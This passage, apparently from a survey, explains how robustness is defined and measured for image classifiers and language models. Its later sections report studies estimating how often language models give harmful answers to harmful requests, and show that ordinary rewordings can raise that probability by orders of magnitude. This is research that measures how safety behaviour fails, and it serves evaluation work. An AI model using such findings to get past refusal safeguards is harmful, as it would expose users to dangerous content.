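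A limit on how much each pixel value can change also fits poorly with how pictures change in practice. It allows patterns of static that no camera would produce, but excludes a shift of the whole picture by one pixel, because a pixel at the edge of an object might go from black to white.

In the competition's MetaRoom problems, the input changes because a simulated camera moves or turns slightly. The designers record the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes during the movement, and the verifier checks every combination of values within those ranges. A proof therefore covers every view the camera could have during the movement. An error is harder to interpret, because the combination of pixel values may not match any real view. The movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 93 of the 100 problems and found errors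 in six.

Another set uses a second network that slants handwritten digits by an amount controlled by a few numbers. The verifier analyses the two networks together and checks every setting of those numbers within a chosen distance. This describes a realistic change much better than separate limits on each pixel, but the proof covers only images the second network can generate. If those images don't resemble real slanted digits, the proof is weak evidence of robustness to real ones.

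### When the correct answer changes nearby

Local robustness assumes that every input in the region has the same correct label. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues state this assumption and leave it to the user to choose a region where it holds. A verifier can't check the assumption because it would need a specification of the correct label for each input, and local robustness is used because no such specification is available.

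The small network from the hand-worked proof shows what happens when the assumption fails. Suppose the correct answer is A when x₂ is above 0.1 and B otherwise. The network correctly outputs A at (0.6, 0.2), and it is robust there for changes of up to 0.12, because its output stays A until x₂ falls to 0.05. But that range includes (0.6, 0.09), where the correct answer is B, so the proof of robustness also proves that the network is wrong at that point. A network that was always correct would switch to B at 0.1 and therefore fail the robustness check.

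Some of the altered photographs that fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' network clearly showed a different class from the original label. A network that kept the original label on those photographs would get a higher robust accuracy, even though its answers would be wrong.

A smaller radius makes this less likely but leaves more nearby inputs unchecked. Labelled data can reveal some radii that are too large. If two inputs with different correct labels are less than 2ε apart, the regions of radius ε around them overlap, and no model can give each input's correct label throughout its region. The distances that Yang and colleagues measured suggest that such overlaps are rare at the usual radii, at least among images in the standard datasets.

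## What local robustness leaves unchecked: global and probabilistic definitions

A proof of local robustness covers a ball, which is every input within a chosen distance of one test input. When inputs have many dimensions, even thousands of these balls contain almost none of the inputs a model will receive. Suppose a verifier proved a model robust within 0.18 of each of 10,000 random points on Gilmer and colleagues' inner sphere, which has 500 dimensions. The chance that a new random point would fall inside any of these balls is about 10^−370.

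The proofs still support a statistical claim about new inputs. The share of test inputs that pass the local robustness check estimates the share of all inputs from the same distribution that would pass. If all 10,000 test inputs pass, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that no more than 0.03% of inputs from that distribution would fail. This limit has the same weaknesses as a limit on the ordinary error rate.

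### Why no useful classifier is robust everywhere

One apparent remedy is global robustness, which requires local robustness around every possible input:

f(x) = f(x′) for every pair of inputs with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε.

A classifier that outputs at least two different labels cannot satisfy this requirement if its input space is connected, meaning that a continuous path joins any two inputs. A path from an input labeled "cat" to one labeled "dog" can be divided into steps no longer than ε. The label must differ between the two ends of at least one step, and those two inputs are within ε of each other. This holds for any ε above zero, even if the classifier is always right.

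*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) illustrates the problem with a classifier that takes a single number as input. Its training inputs are 0, 0.3 and 0.4 in one class and 0.7 and 1 in the other. The classifier labels all five correctly and switches class at about 0.6946. The nearest training input, 0.7, is about 0.0054 from that point. At any smaller radius, all five training inputs pass a local robustness check, but an input at the switching point fails at every radius.

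With a radius of 0.005, only inputs between about 0.6896 and 0.6996 fail. If inputs are equally likely anywhere between 0 and 1, 1% of them fail, and five random checks would miss all of these failures 95% of the time.

Izza and Marques-Silva also tested 13 binarised networks, a simplified kind that is easier to analyse, trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Their program used two copies of each network to search for two inputs that differed in one pixel value but got different answers. It found such a pair for every network, taking between 0.24 and 158 seconds on a laptop.

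From this they conclude that "any classifier declared local robust is guaranteed not to be so", and that competition results showing networks to be robust must be wrong. That goes too far, because a proof in VNN-COMP covers only the ball around one stated input, and a failure elsewhere does not contradict it. The criticism does apply to anyone who calls a whole network "certified" because of proofs around a sample of inputs.

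The impossibility result also applies to a setting where every combination of pixel values is a possible input, including those that look like static. Yang and colleagues argued that a classifier could be robust at every input if inputs were limited to real photographs and photographs of different classes were always more than ε apart. But a verifier would then need a mathematical description of which inputs are real photographs, and Izza and Marques-Silva see no clear way to build an input distribution into verifiers.

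### Abstaining, or checking only confident answers

One repair, proposed by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson in 2021, is to let a classifier answer "abstain" for inputs where it cannot guarantee robustness. Two inputs within ε of each other may then have different answers only if one of them is "abstain". In the one-value example, the classifier could abstain between 0.6896 and 0.6996. A change of 0.005 could then change the answer from a class to "abstain", but not from one class to the other.

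A model that always abstains meets this definition, so developers also need to report how often the model answers. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a robust accuracy of 0% would have to abstain on every test image it now classifies correctly. Abstaining is practical only for a model whose training has moved its decision boundary away from most of the data.

Another repair requires robustness only where the model is confident. Let conf(x) be the probability that the model gives to its chosen class, and let rad(x) be the distance from x to the nearest input with a different answer. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, state the requirement for a radius r and a confidence threshold κ:

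if conf(x) ≥ κ, then rad(x) ≥ r, for every input x.

Two classes tie at a decision boundary, so neither can have a probability above 50% there. A confidence threshold above 50% therefore exempts the boundary itself. The model can still fail if its confidence rises too steeply on either side. Goodfellow and colleagues, for example, altered digits so that a network misclassified them with high confidence.

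Checking this requirement for every input is still very hard. According to Blohm and colleagues, the programs that can do it handle only networks with a few hundred parameters.

### Certifying most confident inputs from a sample

Blohm and colleagues instead certify that the requirement holds for most of the confident inputs. Their method needs a random sample of inputs and a program, either a verifier or an attack, that measures rad(x) for each one. The user also chooses three small numbers, α, p and δ.

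With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample then supports the following conclusion for every radius r and a range of thresholds κ at once. If no sampled input has a confidence of at least κ and a radius below r, then

Pr(rad(X) < r given conf(X) ≥ κ) < α/p,

where X is a new random input. The threshold has to be low enough for the sample to show that at least a share p of all inputs reach it. In the main experiments, α was 0.0001 and both p and δ were 0.01. A user could then be 99% confident that fewer than 1% of the inputs above the threshold had a radius smaller than r.

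These settings require 989,534 sampled inputs, whether each input is a digit with 784 values or a photograph with 150,528. The sample size does not depend on the number of values because the method reduces every input to two numbers, its radius and its confidence. Each input becomes a point on a plane, and the counterexamples for a given r and κ are the points in one corner, where the radius is below r and the confidence is at least κ. The sample must include a point from every corner whose probability is at least α.

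The number of draws this takes depends on how varied the corners are, which statisticians measure by the VC dimension, the largest number of points from which the corners can pick out every possible subset. Here it is two. Among any three points, a corner that contains both the one with the largest radius and the one with the lowest confidence must also contain the third, so no corner can pick out just those two. If a single point has both the largest radius and the lowest confidence, no corner can pick it out alone.

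Leaving out a term that is negligible here, the sample size s must satisfy

s ≥ (2/(α ln 2)) × [ln(2/δ) + 2 ln(2s)].

The 2 in front of ln(2s) is the VC dimension, and the number of input values does not appear in the formula. Checking one radius and one threshold chosen in advance would take about 46,000 draws at the same confidence level. Covering all radii and thresholds at once takes roughly 20 times as many.

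Measuring the radius of each sampled input gets harder as networks grow. For a network with 9.5 million parameters, Blohm and colleagues used a gradient attack, which took about five hours per run when the network was adversarially trained. Since an attack may miss the nearest error, the result covers only errors that the attack can find. They also used a verifier to test networks of up to 1.7 million parameters, with 31,635 inputs and a looser limit of 5%.

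The sample is a bigger weakness. The researchers didn't have a million fresh photographs, so they added random noise to held-out ones. They proved that if the sampled distribution differs from the real one by a total variation distance of Λ, the limit rises from α/p to (α + Λ)/(p − Λ). With the main settings, a Λ of 0.001 raises the limit from 1% to 12%, and a Λ of 0.005 makes it useless.

They compared the results with 10,000 real test pictures in 230 runs, and the limits appeared to hold in 211. The apparent failure rate of 8% is well above the 1% they had chosen, though they attribute most of the failures to a few unrepresentative splits of the data. The method seems to tolerate imperfect sampling fairly well, but its formal guarantee covers the noisy copies and extends to real pictures only if the two distributions are very close.

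### Allowing a small share of errors

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that local robustness is too strong because a network fails if it makes one error in a ball, even on an input that would practically never arise without an attacker. They also argue that it is too weak because it covers only the inputs that someone chose to check, and there is no principled guidance on which to choose.

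They proposed a definition that covers the whole input distribution but permits rare failures. Let x and x′ be two independent random inputs, and let f(x) be the list of probabilities that the model gives to the classes. The model is probabilistically robust if

Pr(‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ k‖x′ − x‖ given ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − ρ.

In words, when two random inputs are close together, their outputs must also be close, except in a fraction ρ of cases. The constant k limits how fast the outputs can change.

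This is difficult to test on photographs because two independently chosen photographs are almost never within ε of each other. A tester therefore needs a formula for the input distribution. Mangal and colleagues suggest using a standard distribution when the real one is unknown, but the result then applies to the standard distribution rather than the real one. They describe an algorithm but report no experiments.

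Most later work returns to a ball around one input. For an input x with the correct label y, and a random perturbation u from a stated distribution, the violation probability is

v(x) = Pr(f(x + u) ≠ y),

where f now gives a single label. The model is probabilistically robust at x with tolerance ρ if v(x) is at most ρ. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, use this version. It answers the complaint that local robustness is too strong, but it still covers only the inputs that someone checks. Even a tolerance of zero is slightly weaker than local robustness, since errors with zero probability, such as those of a classifier that is wrong only about rational numbers, don't count.

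### Estimating very small shares

When errors are rare, estimating v(x) from ordinary random draws takes a very large sample. Importance sampling instead draws from a distribution that produces errors more often, then reweights the results to correct for the change, as one would for a biased test set. An error at z gets weight p(z)/g(z), where p is the density of the original perturbed inputs and g is the density of the new ones.

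Suppose errors fill one millionth of a ball, and the tester finds a distribution that lands evenly among them 10% of the time. Each error drawn then has a weight of 0.00001. About 100 of 1,000 draws will be errors, which gives an estimate of one in a million, usually accurate to within 20%. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 million draws to find as many errors.

Importance sampling requires the tester to know roughly where the violations are. Mangal and colleagues propose first using a method related to interval bounds to mark out regions that contain every violation, then sampling inside those regions. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2019), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, rejected importance sampling because it works poorly when each input has many values. They instead used multilevel splitting, which approaches the violations in stages.

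Let s(z) be the highest score the model gives to any wrong class, minus its score for the correct class. The model fails when s(z) reaches zero. Multilevel splitting sets a series of rising levels, L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0, with L₀ = −∞, and uses the identity

Pr(s ≥ 0) = Pr(s ≥ L₁) × Pr(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × … × Pr(s ≥ 0 given s ≥ L_(K−1)).

If each factor is 10%, six of them multiply to one in a million, but none is hard to estimate because one draw in ten succeeds.

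The program starts with, say, 10,000 random points in the ball and keeps the 1,000 with the highest values of s. The lowest value among these becomes L₁. It copies the remaining points until there are 10,000 again, then moves each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that would take s below L₁ or move the point outside the ball. This spreads the copies over the region where s is at least L₁. The program then repeats the process to find L₂.

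With 1,000 steps per point, six levels take about 60 million runs of the model, which is hardly better than ordinary sampling. Splitting has an advantage when errors are rarer. If the probability of an error is 10^−12, splitting needs about twice as many runs as before, while ordinary sampling needs a million times as many.

Webb and colleagues tested this on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of 500 properties could fail and 328 could not. Splitting found a failure for each of the 172 in about three seconds. Ordinary sampling with ten billion draws took about three minutes per property and missed eight of the 172 failures. Neither method reported a failure for the other 328.

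If a ball contains no errors, the levels never reach zero, so the program stops once its running estimate falls below a chosen minimum. This is strong statistical evidence, but not proof. Splitting could also miss an isolated region of errors if the model's scores around it did not indicate that an error was near.

The estimates can also show changes in robustness that a pass-or-fail check at one radius would miss. Webb and colleagues tracked an MNIST network as they trained it to be provably robust to perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel. Its violation probabilities fell for perturbations of up to 0.2, but for perturbations of up to 0.3 they began to rise after about 20 passes through the training data.

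### One point in a million

Suppose that one millionth of a ball's volume gets a wrong answer and that all points in the ball are equally likely.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Local robustness | Fails |
| Probabilistic robustness with a tolerance of 0.1% | Passes, with errors 1,000 times rarer than the limit |
| 1,000 random draws | 99.9% chance of finding no error |

Local robustness is the right test if somebody may search for errors. In a Euclidean ball with 3,072 dimensions, a flat boundary that cuts off a millionth of the volume is only about 9% of the radius from the centre, so an attacker who can follow the gradient could reach an error with a change far smaller than the limit. If errors filled the whole 0.1% that the probabilistic check tolerates, the boundary would be about 6% of the radius away, so passing that check provides very little protection. When errors fill only a millionth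 of the volume, an attacker limited to random noise would need about 693,000 tries for an even chance of success, which may be feasible against an automated service.

When inputs change by chance, as with camera noise, the probability of an error is more informative than a pass or fail. A ball of inputs fails the local robustness test whether one point in it is misclassified or half of them are. Webb and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer deciding whether to use a network in a driverless car. No such network is likely to be perfect, so the manufacturer needs to know how often it fails.

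The tolerance should depend on how much harm an error does and how often people use the model. At a billion uses a day, a tolerance of 0.1% would allow a million errors a day. A 0.1% tolerance is reasonable for a photo-sorting program whose users can easily correct mistakes, but not for a system in which each error could injure someone.

The 1,000 random draws are useful only as a quick check for common errors. By the rule of three, even showing that the error rate is within the 0.1% tolerance would take about 3,000 draws without an error.

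### Which changes occur, and how often

All these probabilities depend on the assumed distribution of perturbations. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* that testers rarely know this distribution and mostly use uniform or Gaussian noise for convenience. Real perturbations can vary with the input. For example, a camera may produce more noise in dark areas, and motion blur depends on how fast an object is moving.

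They propose reporting the lowest probability of a correct answer across a set of plausible distributions. This can't be higher than the probability for any one distribution in the set or lower than the worst-case result. If the set includes every distribution, one of them puts all its probability on a single error, so the measure equals the worst-case result. In the one-in-a-million ball, the probability of a correct answer is 99.9999% under uniform noise, but the lowest probability is zero if every distribution is allowed.

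The balls also differ in how much they matter, because some kinds of input arise more often than others. Wang and colleagues define a model's overall robustness as the average of its scores at individual inputs, weighted by the input distribution. For the failure rate in use, the weights should come from the deployment distribution:

failure rate in use = Σ w_i v_i,

where w_i is the share of uses that ball i represents and v_i is its violation probability.

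Suppose 5% of the scenes in a road-scene test set are foggy, and v is 1% for foggy scenes and one in a million for clear ones. The average failure rate over the test set is about 0.05%. If 30% of the scenes in use are foggy, the failure rate is about 0.3%, six times as high. An unweighted count of balls that pass or fail would not show this increase.

The balls contain almost none of the scenes a car will meet, so each weight stands for all scenes of the same kind. The calculation assumes that the model handles untested foggy scenes about as well as the tested ones. A cautious tester could instead count every use outside the checked regions as a failure. For photographs, nearly all uses would then count as failures, but ACAS Xu has only five inputs, so a set of regions can cover every allowed state and leave no failures to add.

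### Training for probabilistic robustness

Adversarial training lowers the highest loss in the ball around each training input. Robey and colleagues replace that maximum with the loss that only a fraction ρ of perturbations exceed, so a few extreme ones no longer determine what the model learns. Their algorithm samples several random perturbations of each image and trains mainly on those with the highest loss.

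They report that on CIFAR-10 this beat every method they compared it with by six percentage points when the test required correct predictions on 99% of the points in a ball. They also say it takes considerably less computation than adversarial training.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods using 229 models, and its timings contradict the claim about computation. The table shows results for one network design on CIFAR-10. A picture passes if the model classifies it correctly under at least 99% of random changes of up to 0.03 per pixel value. The benchmark reports the share of pictures that pass only among those the model classifies correctly when unaltered. Multiplying that share by ordinary accuracy gives the approximate share of all test pictures that pass.

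| Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct pictures that pass | All pictures that pass | Seconds per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0% | 89.8% | 85% | 3 |
| One random change per picture | 94.2% | 0% | 94.9% | 89% | 3 |
| Worst of several random changes | 89.9% | 0% | 92.6% | 83% | 61 |
| Standard adversarial training | 83.8% | 46.3% | 98.0% | 82% | 30 |
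| Adversarial training adapted to this goal | 86.4% | 44.0% | 98.2% | 85% | 160 |

The third row shows the method of Robey and colleagues, which took twice as long as standard adversarial training and did worse than adding one random change to each picture. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also say they corrected an error in the original code, which included misclassified pictures when it calculated the share that passed.

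They conclude that adversarial training provides probabilistic robustness "for free", and suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods. The figures for all pictures make this less convincing. At this size of change, adversarial training loses more pictures through lower ordinary accuracy than it gains through robustness, and training with one random change per picture gives the best result with a tenth of the computation. Adversarial training does better for random changes of up to 0.1, where combining accuracy with the average chance of staying correct gives it about 81%, against 78% for training with one random change.

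*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, September 2026) presents a method that accepts more worst-case errors in return for fewer errors under random noise. The method generates altered pictures by a noisy search that favours small changes and high loss, then gives less weight in training to those with the highest loss. The table compares it with standard adversarial training. The last two columns give the average chance that an answer stays correct under random noise of two strengths.

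| Pictures and training method | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Noise of 0.1 | Noise of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 82.0% | 45.8% | 95.3% | 77.0% |
| CIFAR-10, new method | 82.4% | 32.5% | 95.5% | 80.6% |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 49.6% | 24.0% | 92.1% | 59.0% |
| CIFAR-100, new method | 50.0% | 17.3% | 92.3% | 67.1% |

The new method barely helps with weaker noise. With stronger noise, it gains about four percentage points on CIFAR-10 and eight on CIFAR-100, but under attack it loses 13 and 7 points, respectively. Compared with the best of the other methods tested, it gains only about two points on CIFAR-10 and less than one on CIFAR-100, although the best other method on CIFAR-100 classified only 42.6% of unaltered pictures correctly. The trade-off makes sense for a model that will face strong random noise and no attacker.

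## Language models: reworded questions and rare failures

Local and probabilistic robustness both depend on a distance between inputs, and text has no natural one. Changing "take 20 mg" to "take 200 mg" adds one character and makes the instruction dangerous. "How far is Paris from Rome?" and "What distance separates the Italian capital from the French one?" share only one word, but the correct answer is the same. A tester can count the changed characters or words, but the count is a poor guide to whether the correct answer has changed.

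Testers therefore replace the ball around an input with a set of variants, which are rewritten versions of a question, each with a known correct answer. A robust model should answer all of them correctly. The set is only a sample of the possible rewordings, so a model that passes may still fail on others.

A language model's answer to the same prompt can also vary between runs. The model builds its reply from tokens, which are words or parts of words. It gives every possible next token a probability, and a program usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A model may therefore answer a prompt correctly nine times and wrongly the tenth, whereas an image classifier normally gives the same answer for the same picture every time. According to *ReasonBENCH* (2025), earlier research found that conclusions about models' mathematical reasoning could depend on random seeds, formatting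 and hardware.

### The same question in other words

GSM-Symbolic (2024), an early test of this kind, altered school mathematics problems. It found that small symbolic changes or irrelevant clauses could cause large swings in performance, as described in *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026).

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions. A language model wrote several versions of each question, and two checks removed versions whose meaning had changed. Human reviewers looked at about 1,250 pairs of questions and agreed that both had the same meaning in 92% to 98% of cases. The researchers always took each model's most probable answer to rule out differences between runs.

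Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by no more than five percentage points. GPT-4.1 answered 94.0% of one set of mathematics problems correctly in their original wording and 89.7% on average across all wordings. Flawed rewordings could explain some of that drop, but a stricter check of the questions did not change the overall conclusions.

Individual answers changed much more. For up to 23% of questions, the result for the original wording differed from the most common result across all the wordings. These changes include switches between a wrong answer and no answer. On one set of factual questions, GPT-3.5's result changed for 21.8% of questions, but it answered only 9.1% correctly in the original wording and 6.8% by majority vote. At most 15.9% of its results can therefore have switched between correct and not correct, and the rest of the changes must have been between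 a wrong answer and no answer.

These models are now fairly old, but newer tests of specialised models show a similar pattern. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about microscope slides of tissue. Rewording the questions had no detectable effect on accuracy, but it changed between 8% and 23% of the answers. The most stable system, SlideChat, was about as accurate with the wrong slide or no slide as with the correct one, so consistency alone would not make such a system reliable.

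Harder questions seem to make models less consistent. *FormInv* (2026) gave nine models equivalent versions of mathematical theorems. On an easier set, where accuracy was 86% to 96%, the more accurate models were also more consistent. On a harder set, where accuracy was 38% to 81%, every model was substantially inconsistent, and higher accuracy no longer went with higher consistency.

### Humanity's First Exam

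In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested current models for both kinds of variation by writing simple questions and asking each one repeatedly. The tasks include counting objects in a picture, following an arrow and reordering a list.

The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. At least three of four people then had to answer it correctly without a calculator or other tools. The researchers added variants by changing names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture, and kept only those that at least one model had failed. After further checks, they had 136 families of four prompts, or 544 in all.

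Prompts in a family can have different correct answers, and each prompt has its own answer key. The test therefore does not need the assumption, required for local robustness, that every input in the region has the same correct answer.

Each of 18 models answered every prompt six times. If c of the six answers are correct, the single-try score is c/6. The researchers estimate the chance that four answers to the same prompt would all be correct as

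pass^4 = C(c, 4)/C(6, 4),

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four of the c correct answers, and C(6, 4) is 15. The score is 1 if all six answers are correct, 1/3 if five are, 1/15 if four are, and zero otherwise. For a whole family, they multiply the four prompts' scores:

family pass^4 = pass^4(prompt 1) × pass^4(prompt 2) × pass^4(prompt 3) × pass^4(prompt 4).

This score estimates the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it tries each prompt four times. One wrong answer among the 24 recorded for a family lowers the family's score from 1 to 1/3.

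The top five models scored between 96% and 98% on single tries, but their family scores averaged 85.8%. All five could solve at least one prompt in every family.

### Where the failures cluster

If a model had a 97% chance of getting each answer right, and its failures were independent, it would get all 16 prompts in a family right with probability 0.97^16, or about 61%. The top models did much better because their failures were concentrated on relatively few prompts, so more families had no failures.

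The table separates failures that cluster within a prompt from failures that cluster across the prompts in a family. The third column is calculated as if all 16 answers were independent. The fourth is calculated from each model's measured score for four answers to the same prompt, so it accounts for repeated failures on one prompt but still treats the four prompts in a family as independent.

| Model | Single-try score | All 16 answers independent | Only the prompts independent | Actual family score |
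|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 90% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 84% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 84% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 59% | 81% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 77% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 70% | 73.7% |

Most of the difference between the third column and the last comes from models failing the same prompt repeatedly. Failures cluster only weakly within families. Across the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of families with any failure had failures on just one prompt, and the model answered the other three prompts correctly all six times.

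These failures look more like isolated errors close to inputs that the model handles well than like a missing ability, which we would expect to make the model fail most prompts in the family. Different models also tended to fail on the same prompts. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, giving 78 wrong answers out of 108. The other three prompts produced 11 wrong answers in total.

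About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading a picture, for example by miscounting objects or losing track of a path. More reasoning before answering did little to prevent these mistakes. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its family score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

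The researchers selected prompts that models had failed, so these scores don't measure how often models fail on everyday questions. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts, so the researchers could not have selected prompts based on those models' failures. These newer models may still share weaknesses with the ones used for selection.

The comparison with people is also limited. People answered 90.8% of the final original questions correctly, which is below the best models' single-try scores. Kelly and colleagues attributed all the mistakes to human error, but they did not test people on the variants or ask them the same question repeatedly, so a person's family score is unknown.

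### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Six answers to each of 544 prompts can reveal common failures, but not a failure that occurs once in a million uses. By the rule of three, a model that answers 1,000 prompts without a failure could still have an error rate of 0.3%.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each prompt x by measuring p(x), the probability that the model's answer shows a particular unwanted behaviour. Two prompts may both produce a safe answer when tried once, even though p(x) is one in a thousand for the first and one in a billion for the second.

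Let Q(n) be the value of p(x) that only one prompt in n exceeds. This is roughly the highest failure probability that a tester should expect to find among n prompts. Jones and colleagues transform each probability into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives a few standard shapes for the upper end of a distribution. For the shape that the researchers assume, the highest expected score rises in a straight line as ln n increases. Converting back to probabilities gives

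−ln Q(n) = A n^(−s),

where A and s are constants. They find the line from the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

The formula implies that each tenfold increase in n multiplies ln Q(n) by the same factor. In the invented example below, the first two rows are measurements and the rest are forecasts.

| Number of prompts | Highest failure probability |
|---|---|
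| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million | 1 in 340 |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts asking for dangerous chemical or biological information. They compared forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts with the highest probabilities among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000.

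Some of the other forecasts were badly wrong. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the remaining 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders, a factor of about 3,000. The forecasts were too low, the more dangerous direction, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

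Small probabilities of failure add up over many prompts. If a model answers 100,000 prompts that each have a one in 100,000 chance of failure, it has a 63% chance of failing at least once. A developer who looked only for prompts that often cause failures would miss this risk.

The largest extrapolations in these experiments were to roughly a thousand times as many prompts as in the test. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions, but they lacked the means to check. Ten data points are also a weak basis for such a long extrapolation, particularly if the sample misses a small group of prompts that behave differently from the rest.

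### Measuring a rare answer to one prompt

In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific wording of a harmful answer, which a program can calculate directly. They did not measure the full probability of a harmful answer, which includes the many other ways a model could express the same information.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability that a model gives any answer that an automated judge classes as harmful. They first showed how much a test can miss when it checks only one answer per request. Five freely downloadable models answered 313 harmful requests, once with their most probable answer and then with 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request.

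| Model | Requests with a harmful most probable answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Sampling 10,000 answers to every prompt takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, drawing answers from an altered copy of the model that produces harmful ones more often. This let them estimate harmful-answer probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. At that rate, 500 answers from the unaltered model would have about a 95% chance of including no harmful ones.

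They then applied the method to 309 requests, each reworded in 25 ordinary ways. The rewordings were not designed to bypass the model's safeguards, but they changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest rewording.

The very small estimates are hard to check, because 10,000 ordinary answers are too few to confirm a probability of one in a million. The high estimates are easier to check, and when Angell and colleagues sampled ordinary answers to the rewordings they had estimated to be riskiest, harmful answers did appear sooner. A low failure probability for one wording is therefore weak evidence about the same request worded differently.

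The researchers also used estimates for 30% of the rewordings to accurately predict the highest risks among the other 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so most of the original requests probably had versions in both groups. Predicting the risk of entirely new requests would be a harder test.

The method requires access to the model's parameters, and the judge can make mistakes. The experiments covered single replies by models that do not reason at length before answering.

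### Rare failures over random prompts

The other source of randomness is the prompt. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) always take the model's most probable next token and estimate how often random inputs make that token a particular rare one. They study probabilities between 10^−5 and 10^−9.

The method applies multilevel splitting to the lists of numbers from which a model calculates next-token scores. Each level brings the target token closer to having the highest score.

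Parulekar and Liu's method cannot sample these lists from their true distribution, so it uses a fitted approximation. Where the approximation was poor, some estimates were far too low. A rival method tended to give estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's method scored better on most measures that weight overestimates and underestimates equally, while the rival did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. A developer looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer the method that overestimates.

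The benchmark's reference probabilities come from running the models on 2^32 random inputs, about 4.3 billion. An event with a probability of 10^−9 would occur only about four times in that many runs, so the reference figures are noisy at that level. This many runs were possible because the models are tiny, with one, two or four layers. A single output token is also much simpler than harmful behaviour, which a model can express in many ways.

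*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RARETRAP, a method that needs only a model's prompts and replies. It measures how often replies run to at least 20,000 tokens or consist almost entirely of repetition, both of which waste computing power. To define a distribution of prompts, it draws 200 random numbers and converts them into a string of 40 tokens, using the positions of tokens in a second model's internal map. Multilevel splitting then concentrates on the prompts that produce the longest or most repetitive replies.

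Four comparisons with ordinary sampling gave consistent results, but the estimates depended heavily on which model supplied the map. The table shows the estimated share of prompts that led to replies of at least 20,000 tokens.

| Model tested | Prompts from its own map | Prompts from Qwen3-0.6B's map |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.5% | 38.5% |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.9% | 9.0% |
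| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

For Nemotron Nano, switching to the other map reduced the estimate by a factor of 59, although the model had not changed. The figures also do not describe ordinary use, since few people type random strings of tokens. Eshra and colleagues present the figures as a common basis for comparing models, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence".

### A probability belongs to a distribution of prompts

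Each overall failure rate in these studies is an average of p(x) over some distribution of prompts, so it can change when the distribution does. Even a small shift in the distribution can matter when failures are rare. A shift of 0.0001 in total variation distance would barely change an error rate of 5%, but it could raise an error rate of one in a million about a hundredfold.

Suppose a model fails on 10% of prompts of a certain kind, and one in a million prompts during testing is of that kind. These prompts then cause one failure in 10 million uses. If a new feature makes them 100 times as common, the same model fails on them once in 100,000 uses. At a billion uses a day, these failures rise from 100 a day to 10,000.

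Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and prompts in use come from the same distribution, but they acknowledge that people trying to cause failures may adapt their prompts to the model. Angell and colleagues' estimates for single prompts avoid this problem, but generalizing from them to other prompts raises it again.

### Replaying real conversations

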